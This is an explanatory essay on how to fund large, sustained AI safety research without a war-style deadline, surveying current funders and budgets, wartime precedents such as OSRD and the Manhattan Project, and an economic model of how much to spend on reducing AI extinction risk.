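# How to fund large, sustained AI safety research in peacetime without a compelling deadline

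## What AI safety research costs and who pays for it now

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it works, and other groups test models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. The worst outcomes the field considers are human extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and the chance of either is called existential risk. Researchers work at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known), and at nonprofit laboratories, universities and a few government bodies.

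Governments have spent very large sums on research at short notice during wars. AI safety research has to be funded in peacetime, when no event or agreed date forces a government to set aside its ordinary budget limits. It competes with hospitals, roads and other science for public money, and with other causes for private money.

AI safety research needs funding that is both large and sustained, and a field can raise a large sum that doesn't last. The Long-Term Future Fund, a small funder founded in 2017, gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025, then closed in August 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders. A researcher considering leaving a secure post wants to know about the third year of funding as well as the first. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research nonprofit's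 announcement of its 2025 fundraising, lists long-term positions and the ability to withstand changes in the funding climate among the benefits of having several funders.

### What the money buys

Most AI safety research funding pays for staff and computing. FAR.AI planned to use funding commitments of over $30 million to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team, support at least 20 fellows a year, and run three alignment workshops a year instead of two. It did not state how many years the commitments cover, so they can't be used to calculate a cost per researcher.

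Compute, the computing capacity used to train, run and study AI models, is the cost that sets AI safety research apart from fields such as philosophy or pure mathematics. To learn how a large model behaves, a team has to run it, often many thousands of times. The largest private funder, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), now encourages its grantees to request bigger compute budgets, and higher salaries so that they can compete for staff (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). Some support arrives as compute rather than cash. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers $50 million a year in computer access for five years, for work on the safety of AI agents (The News International, *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*).

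AI safety grants vary widely in size. At the high end, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that aims to scale up rigorous alignment research. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep a possibly untrustworthy model from doing damage. The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) created, makes mid-sized grants, typically between £50,000 and £1 million per project, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

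Funding new researchers costs comparatively little. By 1 November 2026, BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 95 grants to people switching careers into AI safety or biosecurity. Manifund puts the total at $5.65 million, or roughly $59,000 per grant. BlueDot's 1,181 "rapid grants" for small projects average about $3,000.

Government money is most visible in testing. The AI Security Institute examines leading systems before their public release and does its own research. In *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Reid (2026) describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates cutting-edge models.

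### Who pays

The table lists the main private and philanthropic funders as they appeared in Manifund's bulletin on 1 November 2026. Manifund is a small funder too, and it warns that many of its numbers are best guesses from public information. The last column shows how firm each figure is.

| Payer | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Public grant lists; its own forecast |
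| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; over $130M in preparation in June 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Staff member's figure; target since removed from its site |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 2026 figure is a ceiling across all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no yearly figure | $100M | Plan in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Its own totals; most, but not all, goes to AI risk |
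| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Estimate; private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Announcement; estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11M | Running totals, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no yearly figure | about $10M | €50M promised over three to seven years |
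| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Its own data, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund (successor to the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | Grant database; estimate |
| **Sum of the rows** | **about $566M** | **about $1.85B** | Simple addition, with some double counting |

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder, with 72% of the 2025 column and 54% of the 2026 column. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also supplies $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and is one of the backers of Lightcone Commons, so the table has fewer independent sources than rows.

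The 2026 total is less certain than the 2025 total. Four of the larger 2026 entries (the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis) add up to $650 million, and they are an estimate, a withdrawn target, a ceiling and a plan. The apparent tripling in one year is also partly due to missing figures in the 2025 column. For example, Astralis had already deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, but nobody has published how much of that fell in 2025.

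The table leaves out governments because their spending is hard to split into the same years. The Alignment Project had over £27 million available in February 2026 and made its first awards to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That money is both public and private, and includes £5.6 million from OpenAI. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI a further £120 million as part of a wider package, described in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. The public money announced in Britain that autumn for testing and studying frontier models was still a fraction of what one private foundation expected to commit that year.

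### Why the totals disagree

There are at least three published figures for Coefficient Giving's spending in 2025. Coefficient Giving reports commitments of $351 million, the bulletin gives $409 million, and the organisation's main AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI, lists grants worth $324 million.

The totals differ mostly in scope. Manifund reached $409 million by adding the $324 million on one public list to the $85 million on another, which covers a second fund for opportunities across global catastrophic risks, a category wider than AI. Coefficient's $351 million covers technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training, events and other efforts to enlarge the field), whichever fund paid. Part of the reason it exceeds the $324 million is presumably that the public lists omit some grants. Past entries in those lists also change. The second fund's 2025 entry fell from $97 million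 to $85 million within two weeks in autumn 2026, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

By Coefficient's own definition, its commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, with $1 billion or more expected in 2026, nearly three times the 2025 figure. The table compares the same $1 billion with the wider 2025 figure of $409 million, which reduces the increase to about two and a half times. Coefficient's own series is the better guide to the trend.

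The amount a funder promises in a year can also differ from the amount it pays out. A three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, provides about $23 million a year, but the funder may count the whole amount in the year it decides to make the grant. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an *Inside Philanthropy* report relayed by Manifund.

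The Foundation's grants are also hard to classify. It gave about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), but the bulletin counts none of it as AI safety. For 2026 the relevant programme is "AI resilience", which covers the safety of models, defence against biological and cyber threats, and the effects of AI on young people. The Foundation had not published a list of those grants by 1 November, so the $250 million in the table could include a good deal of AI safety research or little.

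Some money is counted twice because some funders give to other funders. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round. Manifund judges that such overlaps do not change the overall picture, which seems right because the regranting funds are so much smaller than Coefficient.

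The largest unknown is what frontier AI companies spend on safety research, which the table does not include. These companies employ many safety researchers and give them access to models and compute that outsiders rarely get, but they mostly do not publish what this costs. CNA reports that Anthropic's operating expenses exceeded $12 billion in 2025. If 5% of that went to safety research (a figure chosen only for illustration), Anthropic alone would have spent $600 million, more than every payer in the 2025 column combined. Any estimate of world spending on AI safety research therefore either excludes what the companies spend or relies on a guess about it.

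### The comparison with capital spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, 2026). At the end of October, the guidance was $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Most of the money goes to AI, according to a *New York Times* account cited in International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026).

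The $1.85 billion in the table, the total expected for outside safety funding in 2026, is about a quarter of one per cent of that. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that the same four companies and Oracle were spending roughly $2.5 billion a day in their most recent quarter. At that rate, they spend $1.85 billion in about eighteen hours.

The ratio compares different kinds of spending. Capital spending pays for buildings and chips that last for years and serve all kinds of cloud customers, while safety funding pays largely for salaries. The ratio also leaves out the companies' internal safety work and doesn't account for the safety experiments that some of the new data centres will run. A comparison with a single developer avoids the first problem but not the other two. OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according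 to a report by The Information relayed in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), and the outside safety total is about 4% of that. Even with any plausible correction for internal budgets, spending on safety research remains far smaller than investment in AI itself.

The gap has been narrowing on at least one measure. Between 2024 and 2026, the four companies' capital spending roughly tripled, while Coefficient's commitments to AI safety rose about sixfold. Neither ratio shows how much safety research is worth funding. That depends on what the research can achieve and how much risk it removes, and a relatively small amount could be enough. The comparison does show that money is available for more, because a sum many times today's safety funding would be a small addition to what the industry already raises from its revenues and investors.

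### In what sense there is no deadline

A deadline compels a government to spend when enough people agree on the date and the consequence of missing it. AI has no such agreed date, and informed forecasts of when very capable systems will arrive range from the late 2020s to about the middle of the century.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the early end. Its April 2026 update put its central milestone, an AI system that could take over the programming work of a leading AI company, in the late 2020s. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, is at the late end. In June 2026 it published a median expert estimate of 2050 for a far more demanding milestone, AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. That estimate is conditional on such a system arriving before 2100.

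Part of the twenty-year spread comes from different definitions. Someone could consistently expect automated programming in 2028 and the Institute's milestone decades later, if medicine, law and management proved much harder to master than code. Part of it is real disagreement about how quickly automated programming would lead to the Institute's milestone. Neither forecast gives a date for harm, because systems well short of either milestone could cause serious damage, and there might be none even after both are reached. Even people who take the danger seriously therefore don't agree on when the research has to be finished.

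Some of the people closest to the field reject this description and think the deadline is already near. The head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving writes that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, citing rapid gains in capability, the rise of coding agents and the revenue growth of frontier companies. Coefficient has set up a team to plan for that case. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly wrote in September 2026 that AI systems were starting to contribute to their own improvement across the industry, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

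These people may be right about the technology. They have better access to it than most forecasters, though the companies among them also gain when investors believe that progress is fast. But only those who share their conviction act on it. It led Coefficient to commit $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Neither their conviction nor a run of incidents with AI agents in 2026 has given any legislature a deadline that overrides its budget rules.

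The grantmaker at Coefficient adds that the forecasts are uncertain, and that most of the work would be worth doing even if powerful AI took much longer. If powerful AI arrives soon, funders have to provide large sums almost at once, since organisations need time to hire and expand before they can use the money. If it takes much longer, the same organisations will still need funding in the 2040s, through many budgets and several changes of government.

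## How rearmament and war paid for research, 1934 to 1946

British governments between the world wars also had to budget for a danger without knowing when it would come. They thought another great war was possible, but they also had heavy debts and new social programmes to pay for. From 1919 to 1932, they dealt with the uncertainty by assuming that the war was at least ten years away.

### The Ten Year Rule

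On 15 August 1919, the War Cabinet required the armed services to prepare their budgets as if the British Empire would fight no great war in the next ten years, an assumption later known as the Ten Year Rule. In *The fourth arm of defence*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, Duncan Weldon attributes the decision to the cost of the First World War. Interest on government debt exceeded £300 million a year for most of the 1920s, up from about £20 million in 1913. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, told Parliament that he couldn't cut interest or pensions, didn't want to cut education, and could find large savings only in armaments.

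In 1928 Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister), persuaded the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's central defence planning body, to make the rule a rolling one. The ten years now restarted every year, so the earliest assumed date of a war would stay ten years away until the Cabinet formally dropped the assumption.

Defence spending fell only from around 3% to 2.7% of national income during Churchill's five years at the Treasury, though it had been cut far more straight after the war. The rule may have done more harm to planning. *Between the Wars*, a chapter of the official history of the British war economy, recounts that in 1928 the officers responsible for military supplies asked what sort of war they should prepare for, including whether the country would be mountainous or flat, whether it would be hot or cold, and whether it would have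 railways. The Committee of Imperial Defence couldn't tell them. Without an assumed enemy and scale of fighting, nobody could work out how many factories, ships or workers a war would need. The chapter likens much of the committee's work in these years to "leisurely essay-writing".

### British rearmament and the research that came before it

The Cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan's attack on Manchuria, but didn't release any money. The country was in a depression, and the Cabinet said the decision did not justify raising defence spending regardless of the country's finances. A Defence Requirements Committee began to list the gaps in November 1933, according to The National Archives' *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935* (1935). While the committee was still sitting, the Secretary of State for Air warned the Cabinet that almost every other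 power was expanding its air force faster. His programme for 1934 was to form two new home defence squadrons and revive two that existed only on paper.

Spending then rose, slowly at first and later very fast. The figures in the table come from *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of the official history of British war production. They cover equipment and stores, but not pay or other running costs.

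| Year ending March | All services (£ million) | Of which Royal Air Force (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 37.2 | 9.4 |
| 1935 | 42.6 | 9.9 |
| 1936 | 60.7 | 18.6 |
| 1937 | 104.2 | 39.3 |
| 1938 | 182.2 | 66.0 |
| 1939 | 273.1 | 109.9 |

Total defence spending, including pay, rose from £113.9 million in 1934–35 to £382.5 million in 1938–39, or from 2.8% to 7.7% of GDP. Weldon calls it the largest peacetime increase in British history. The government paid for the first small rises out of its budget surplus. It paid for the larger ones by raising income tax and, in 1937, launching a five-year defence loan of £400 million, which it doubled to £800 million in spring 1939. Borrowing over several years meant the services no longer depended entirely on each year's tax revenue.

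The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, resisted throughout. It regarded sound finances as a "fourth arm" of defence, because Britain expected to win a long war by outlasting its enemy, which would take credit and industry. The argument was serious, but it meant that warnings about Germany had little effect on their own. In May 1935 two senior ministers returned from the Continent convinced that Hitler was in earnest, and the immediate financial response was an extra £1 million. In early 1938 the Air Ministry put its minimum programme at £650 million or more by 1941, while the government planned to spend about £500 million on the air force over four years. Germany occupied Austria that March, and by the Munich crisis in September the financial limits on air defence had gone. By then aircraft orders had already reached the capacity of the factories, so money was no longer the main constraint.

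The air force could use the money because its designers had started earlier. In 1934 and 1935 the Air Staff didn't want large orders because fast, all-metal monoplanes were still in development. Buying in bulk would have filled the squadrons with aircraft that were about to become obsolete, so the Air Ministry worked on the new types first. In February 1936 the Cabinet approved a programme of more than 8,000 aircraft over three years, including Hurricanes and Spitfires.

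Even then, production took years. Two years into the programme, manufacturers had delivered about 4,500 aircraft, but the ministry had ordered some 3,000 of them under earlier, less advanced plans, and the Spitfire wasn't yet in production. During the Munich crisis, 6 of the 26 fighter squadrons available for home defence had the most modern fighters, and a year later 26 of 39 did.

Radar, which detects distant aircraft and ships by the radio waves they reflect, also began with little money. Early in 1935 a committee of scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard started to study air defence for the Air Ministry, and a trial that February showed that radio could detect a bomber in flight. The first research funding is usually given as about £10,000, in a financial year when the services spent over £60 million on equipment. A chain of radar stations was working along the coast by September 1939,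 as Weldon notes in his Engelsberg Ideas essay.

Most of the large sums in the table therefore paid for manufacturing. The British case is better evidence that a crisis releases money for production than for research. The research was cheap by comparison, and it had to start while the Treasury was still refusing most requests.

### OSRD and the first American research money

The United States funded research directly through its wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which paid universities and companies to work on military problems, from radar and rockets to malaria. OSRD is the closest historical case to a sudden, large programme of AI safety research. The main modern account is *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022).

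Before 1940 the federal government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. Earlier attempts to fund it on a large scale had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers wanted accountability. On 12 June 1940, with France collapsing, Vannevar Bush gave President Franklin Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). Bush, an engineer, ran the Carnegie Institution, a private research body. He led a small group of science administrators and had the support of the presidents of MIT, Harvard and the National Academy of Sciences. Roosevelt approved the proposal and formally created the NDRC on 27 June, almost a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

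The committee's first money came from the President's discretionary funds, so it didn't have to wait for an appropriation from Congress. With eight members and no other staff, it placed more than 200 contracts within a year. Those early results persuaded Roosevelt to create OSRD in June 1941, with Bush in charge. OSRD had funding from Congress and a broader remit that included medicine and engineering development.

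Spending was $6.2 million in the fiscal year 1940–41, $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43. By the end of the 1945–46 fiscal year the total exceeded $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. The first year's spending was little more than 1% of that total, but it paid for a working organisation. When the United States entered the war in December 1941, OSRD already had procedures, contractors and a record to show Congress.

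A typical project at NDRC, which continued as OSRD's weapons branch, began with an idea from one of NDRC's specialist sections, the Army or Navy, or an Allied government. The section drafted a proposal with a plan, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. To find contractors, it could use a directory that NDRC had compiled in the summer of 1940 by asking universities about their staff, facilities and current research. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. He could also approve urgent requests on the spot. The contractor usually began work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.

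The contract described the problem in general terms, set a date for the final report, and left the method to the researchers. It might run for only six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work went well. OSRD could offer such short terms because it dealt mainly with universities and established companies, whose staff generally had positions to go back to.

OSRD had to make concessions to attract contractors. It reimbursed their overheads, which was new at the time, and changed its patent terms. The original terms let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. They argued that they would be lending their best people at cost and might then lose the rights to ideas they had been developing for years. After long negotiations, NDRC gave companies the first right to patent and kept a free licence for military use.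 The government usually kept ownership where it had paid for the equipment and staff, as at the big university laboratories.

OSRD put speed and quality ahead of cost and an even spread of money. Ten universities received 61.5% of its research spending, and MIT alone received 23.1%, almost all of it for radar. Ten states accounted for about nine-tenths of the spending. Bush and his colleagues rightly expected criticism for concentrating the money this way. In peacetime, members of Congress from the other 38 states would have had good reason to object.

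### The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb also began as a small research programme. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in 1939, after the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged him to look into nuclear fission. NDRC took it over in 1940, though its leaders disagreed about whether fission had any military use. A panel of physicists who weren't closely involved in the work recommended a much stronger effort, but warned that useful results could take years. The programme still cost only a few hundred thousand dollars in 1941. That October, Bush told Roosevelt that the case for a bomb rested entirely on laboratory data, and Roosevelt told him to go ahead.

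The attack on Pearl Harbor two months later led to a larger effort. OSRD didn't know which method would produce enough bomb fuel, so it backed five, three that separated uranium and two that made plutonium. The scientists in charge proposed pilot plants for all five before any had been shown to work, arguing that Germany might be ahead and that even a short delay could be catastrophic. They gave up on one method by the spring of 1943 and on another soon afterwards. On 1 May 1943, OSRD transferred its research contracts, more than 100 of them worth $19 million in all, to the Manhattan Project, the Army's programme to build the bomb.

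The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives the original estimate for the Manhattan Project as about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. It cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, nearly fifteen times as much, though over two more years. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein for the Federation of American Scientists, uses a later estimate, the $400 million that Vannevar Bush guessed when Roosevelt approved an expanded effort. The final bill was about five times that. Either overrun would have put an ordinary programme in serious danger of cancellation.

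Congress had almost no chance to object to the Manhattan Project. The early money came from the President's discretionary funds, and Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that defending a request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" of the project. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress who asked questions or wanted to visit the sites. In February 1944, more than a year into the project, congressional leaders agreed to give the War Department essentially whatever money it asked for. According to the Congressional Research Service, they still knew practically nothing about what they were paying for.

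About 80% of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion went to the fuel plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, accounted for about 4%, or less than $90 million. People who call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety usually have research in mind. OSRD's $536 million, which covered dozens of problems, is a better guide than the Manhattan Project total to what the United States spent on wartime research.

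The lack of scrutiny also caused problems beyond the budget. The work began out of fear of a German bomb, but Germany never committed the resources to build one. As the project grew, most of those involved came to assume that the United States would use the bomb whether or not its enemy had one, and the target shifted from Germany to Japan. Scientists in Chicago tried to open a discussion about this, but the few people in charge of policy never took their proposals seriously. According to Wellerstein, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet spies got in despite the secrecy that kept Congress out. An AI safety research programme funded this way could pursue the wrong problem for years before anyone outside could point it out.

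### What urgency supplied

Urgency gave these programmes five things that peacetime research usually lacks: an agreed goal, money that did not have to compete in the ordinary budget process, a customer for the results, staff moved from other work, and tolerance of failure and parallel attempts.

Bush's first condition for any wartime project was that it would help win the war. He used it to choose between scientifically attractive projects. For example, he put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because he thought the bomb was more likely to be ready during that war. According to the Congressional Research Service, a critical difference between the Manhattan Project and later federal energy research was that the Manhattan Project could turn a threat into one concrete goal, while energy research had to pursue varied sources of supply, commercial viability and environmental protection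 together. AI safety research looks more like energy research, because a funder has to weigh interpretability against testing for dangerous capabilities without an accepted measure of how much either helps prevent serious harm.

Britain borrowed, Roosevelt used discretionary funds, and the Manhattan Project hid its spending. OSRD, however, relied on ordinary appropriations from 1941, and Gross and Sampat still describe its budget as effectively unrestricted. So a special fund mattered most at the start, when few people outside the group around Bush saw the need. Once the United States was at war, Congress was willing to pay through the usual channels. A special fund could help start AI safety research in the same way, but it couldn't by itself produce the political agreement behind the wartime funding.

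The military was the customer for OSRD's research. Army and Navy officers sat on its committees, helped choose problems, arranged field trials and bought the results. Bush later wrote that most of the worthwhile programmes started in the sections where civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem first-hand. A customer can also add very large sums. By 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion of radar equipment, while OSRD's radar division had authorised about $105 million of research contracts since the start of 1943.

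Even when the military wanted new devices, its testers misused them or drew the wrong conclusions from trials. Liaison officers changed so often that OSRD never fully solved the problem, and it eventually sent scientists to the front to show troops how to use the equipment.

Researchers joined quickly from universities and companies. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, OSRD's research had involved 78% of the country's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists. The radar laboratory at MIT started work in November 1940 with about 20 scientists, months before its contract was final, and grew to nearly 4,000 people. Gross and Sampat's *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (2020), an earlier version of their study, notes that contemporaries attributed the response to a shared belief in the need to defeat an enemy, and that the heads of OSRD's divisions were typically volunteers,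 so pay doesn't explain it. Nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in the forces. Even so, scientists were scarcer than money, and those who joined left other research undone. Medical researchers, for instance, turned from peacetime diseases to the needs of soldiers.

AI safety research has to attract people by other means, including pay, because many of the people suited to it can earn more by making AI systems more capable.

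OSRD also funded work that failed, sometimes because it deliberately backed more than one approach to a problem. Nobody knew whether manufacturers could grow enough penicillin from mould, so OSRD's medical committee also supported a search for a synthetic version. Scientists promised the synthetic drug within months but did not deliver it during the war. Production from mould rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945, with each patient needing roughly a million units. The synthetic search may also have done some harm, because companies are said to have hesitated to build plants that a synthetic drug would have made worthless.

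In the malaria programme, researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans. The Army eventually used atabrine, a drug that was already on sale before the war. The programme did help by showing in 1943 that atabrine was safe and effective. It also produced chloroquine, which came too late for the war but was an important treatment for decades afterwards. An auditor in 1945 who counted only new drugs in use would have found none. A peacetime agency that expects such an audit has good reason to back fewer and safer projects.

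### How far the wartime model can be copied

Vannevar Bush himself warned, in his 1945 report to the President on postwar science, against carrying wartime methods over to the very different conditions of peacetime. He had a motive for this warning, since he disliked the idea of government directing civilian research. Gross and Sampat point out that many accounts of OSRD come from people who had run it and had policies to promote. They find the OSRD model most useful in an acute crisis, when losses can spiral if nobody contains the problem quickly.

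Their limits come mostly from comparing OSRD with the responses to climate change and Covid-19. OSRD served one broad group of customers that could order its own units to adopt a new device. Climate research has to serve countless users with different needs, many of whom have already invested in older equipment, and private companies will do much of the work to put it into practice. Gross and Sampat add that politics is now more divided, and that climate change needs far more international coordination than the wartime alliance did. They also note that research capacity has spread across thousands of companies and universities since 1940, so a central agency would have much more to coordinate.

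Most of these limits apply to AI safety too, although some apply less strongly. In 2020, the House Armed Services Committee invoked the wartime effort for AI in general. The main users of safety research are a handful of frontier AI companies, which makes them easier to reach than the users of clean energy. But they are private companies that compete with one another, whereas OSRD's customer had a direct interest in using what the researchers produced. The companies may not adopt a safety method that slows down a product or makes it more expensive unless a government requires it. Rival countries are also developing AI, so the coordination problem looks more like climate change than the wartime alliance.

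The wartime programmes also drew on existing knowledge. Much of the basic science of radar was familiar before the war. Physicists had demonstrated fission in the 1930s, and Alexander Fleming had described penicillin's effect on bacteria in 1929. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of OSRD's leaders, wrote afterwards that the time for basic research is before a crisis. Bush's main argument in 1945 was that government should pay for such research in peacetime. If a serious AI accident prompted billions of dollars in funding at short notice, the money would be much more useful to a field that already had well-tested ideas to develop.

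Finally, OSRD was temporary. Gross and Sampat suggest that coalitions form more easily in a crisis partly because the programme will stop when the crisis does. OSRD closed after the war, and Congress argued for five years about a permanent agency for basic research. The expensive Manhattan Project plants declined, and the American nuclear programme languished until the late 1940s. Much of OSRD's other work survived because permanent bodies with their own budgets took it on. The National Institutes of Health took over the medical research, and the armed services took over the weapons work.

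## How much to spend, and when, if the date of the danger is unknown

In wartime, governments spent what winning seemed to require. A finance ministry with no war or deadline can still estimate how many deaths a given amount of spending would prevent on average, put a monetary value on each death prevented, and compare the total with the cost. Governments already do this when they set rules on road safety and air pollution. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same method to the risk of human extinction from AI.

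### A short calculation

When US agencies write safety rules, they value preventing one death at around $10 million. They get this figure by scaling up what many people would each pay for a small reduction in their own risk, not by pricing a particular person's life.

At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. This is people's willingness to pay, the most they would give up for that reduction in risk. It exceeds annual US economic output per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spreading the sum over 20 years gives $5,000 a person each year, or between 5% and 6% of GDP. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, rounds this to 5%. The calculation counts only people who are alive now.

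Jones compares the result with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He acknowledges that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk for certain. Research might remove only part of it, or none, so Jones built a model that allows for that.

### The model and its results

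The model has one representative person, who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk for a period of several years. At the end of the period humanity either dies out or survives, and survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. The person should keep raising spending until the last dollar buys only as much safety as it costs in lost consumption. Jones's working paper of March 2025 uses these inputs:

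| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Length of the dangerous period | 10 years | 5–20 years |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |

With the baseline inputs, after the country has spent *k* years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

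1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^*k*)

One year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and no amount of money lowers it below 0.5%.

Jones also derives a condition for spending nothing, which is roughly that the effectiveness of spending, multiplied by the length of the period and by willingness to pay, is less than one. Willingness to pay here covers only the part of the risk that spending can remove. A 40-year-old who survives the ten years has about 30 years left to live, not 40, so Jones reduces the $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting, that equals about 120 years of consumption. The removable risk is half of 1%, so removing it is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so Jones finds that the country should spend. If research were five times less effective, or the risk ten times smaller, the product would fall below one and the best amount would be zero.

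The baseline answer is 15.8% of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The average was 8.1% of GDP, and about 65% of the runs gave at least 1%. A third gave zero, because the risk was very small or the spending achieved very little. When he also counted one future generation as large as the present one, the average rose to 18.4%.

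Jones's main conclusion is more modest than these averages. In the published version, he concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. In a Stanford article, Gilson (2026) puts that at more than $310 billion a year for the United States, about 170 times the outside funding for AI safety expected worldwide in 2026. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls a smaller amount, a third of 1% of GDP or $100 billion, "straightforward to justify".

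### A problem with the baseline

The 15.8% doesn't fit the short calculation. Over ten years, that share adds up to 158% of one year's GDP. Jones values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. In his baseline the spending removes two-thirds of that risk, which is worth 40%, so the cost is about four times the benefit.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The working paper measures the value of life in years of consumption, but it counts the consumption that people give up as if the sacrifice lasted one year instead of ten. If all ten years count, the length of the period drops out of the condition for spending nothing. The product falls from 3 to 0.3, and the baseline answer becomes zero, because a full year of GDP would buy a reduction in risk worth 30% of a year's GDP. The simulations appear to use the same formula, so their averages are probably too high as well.

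Whether AI safety research is a good use of money depends heavily on how effective the research is, and the baseline assumption about that is a guess, so this result doesn't show that the research is a poor use of money. The guess is also pessimistic for small budgets. Under the baseline formula, the first $100 billion would lower the risk from 1% to only about 0.999%, but early funding in a research field usually achieves much more than later funding because the first teams can take the most promising problems.

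### What the research would have to achieve

A funder can avoid guessing how effective research will be by calculating how much risk the research would have to remove to justify a given budget. This calculation still requires a value of life, and the value that agencies use for road safety may differ from the one governments apply to extinction.

Judith Chevalier (2025) tests this on asteroids in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of the larger objects that come near Earth, but at first provided little money. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier puts the total cost at a generous $3 billion. She guesses that the effort halved the risk of an impact that destroys all or much of the United States, which lowers the chance over ten years by about 12 in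 a million. With 340 million Americans at risk, this implies that the government valued each life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

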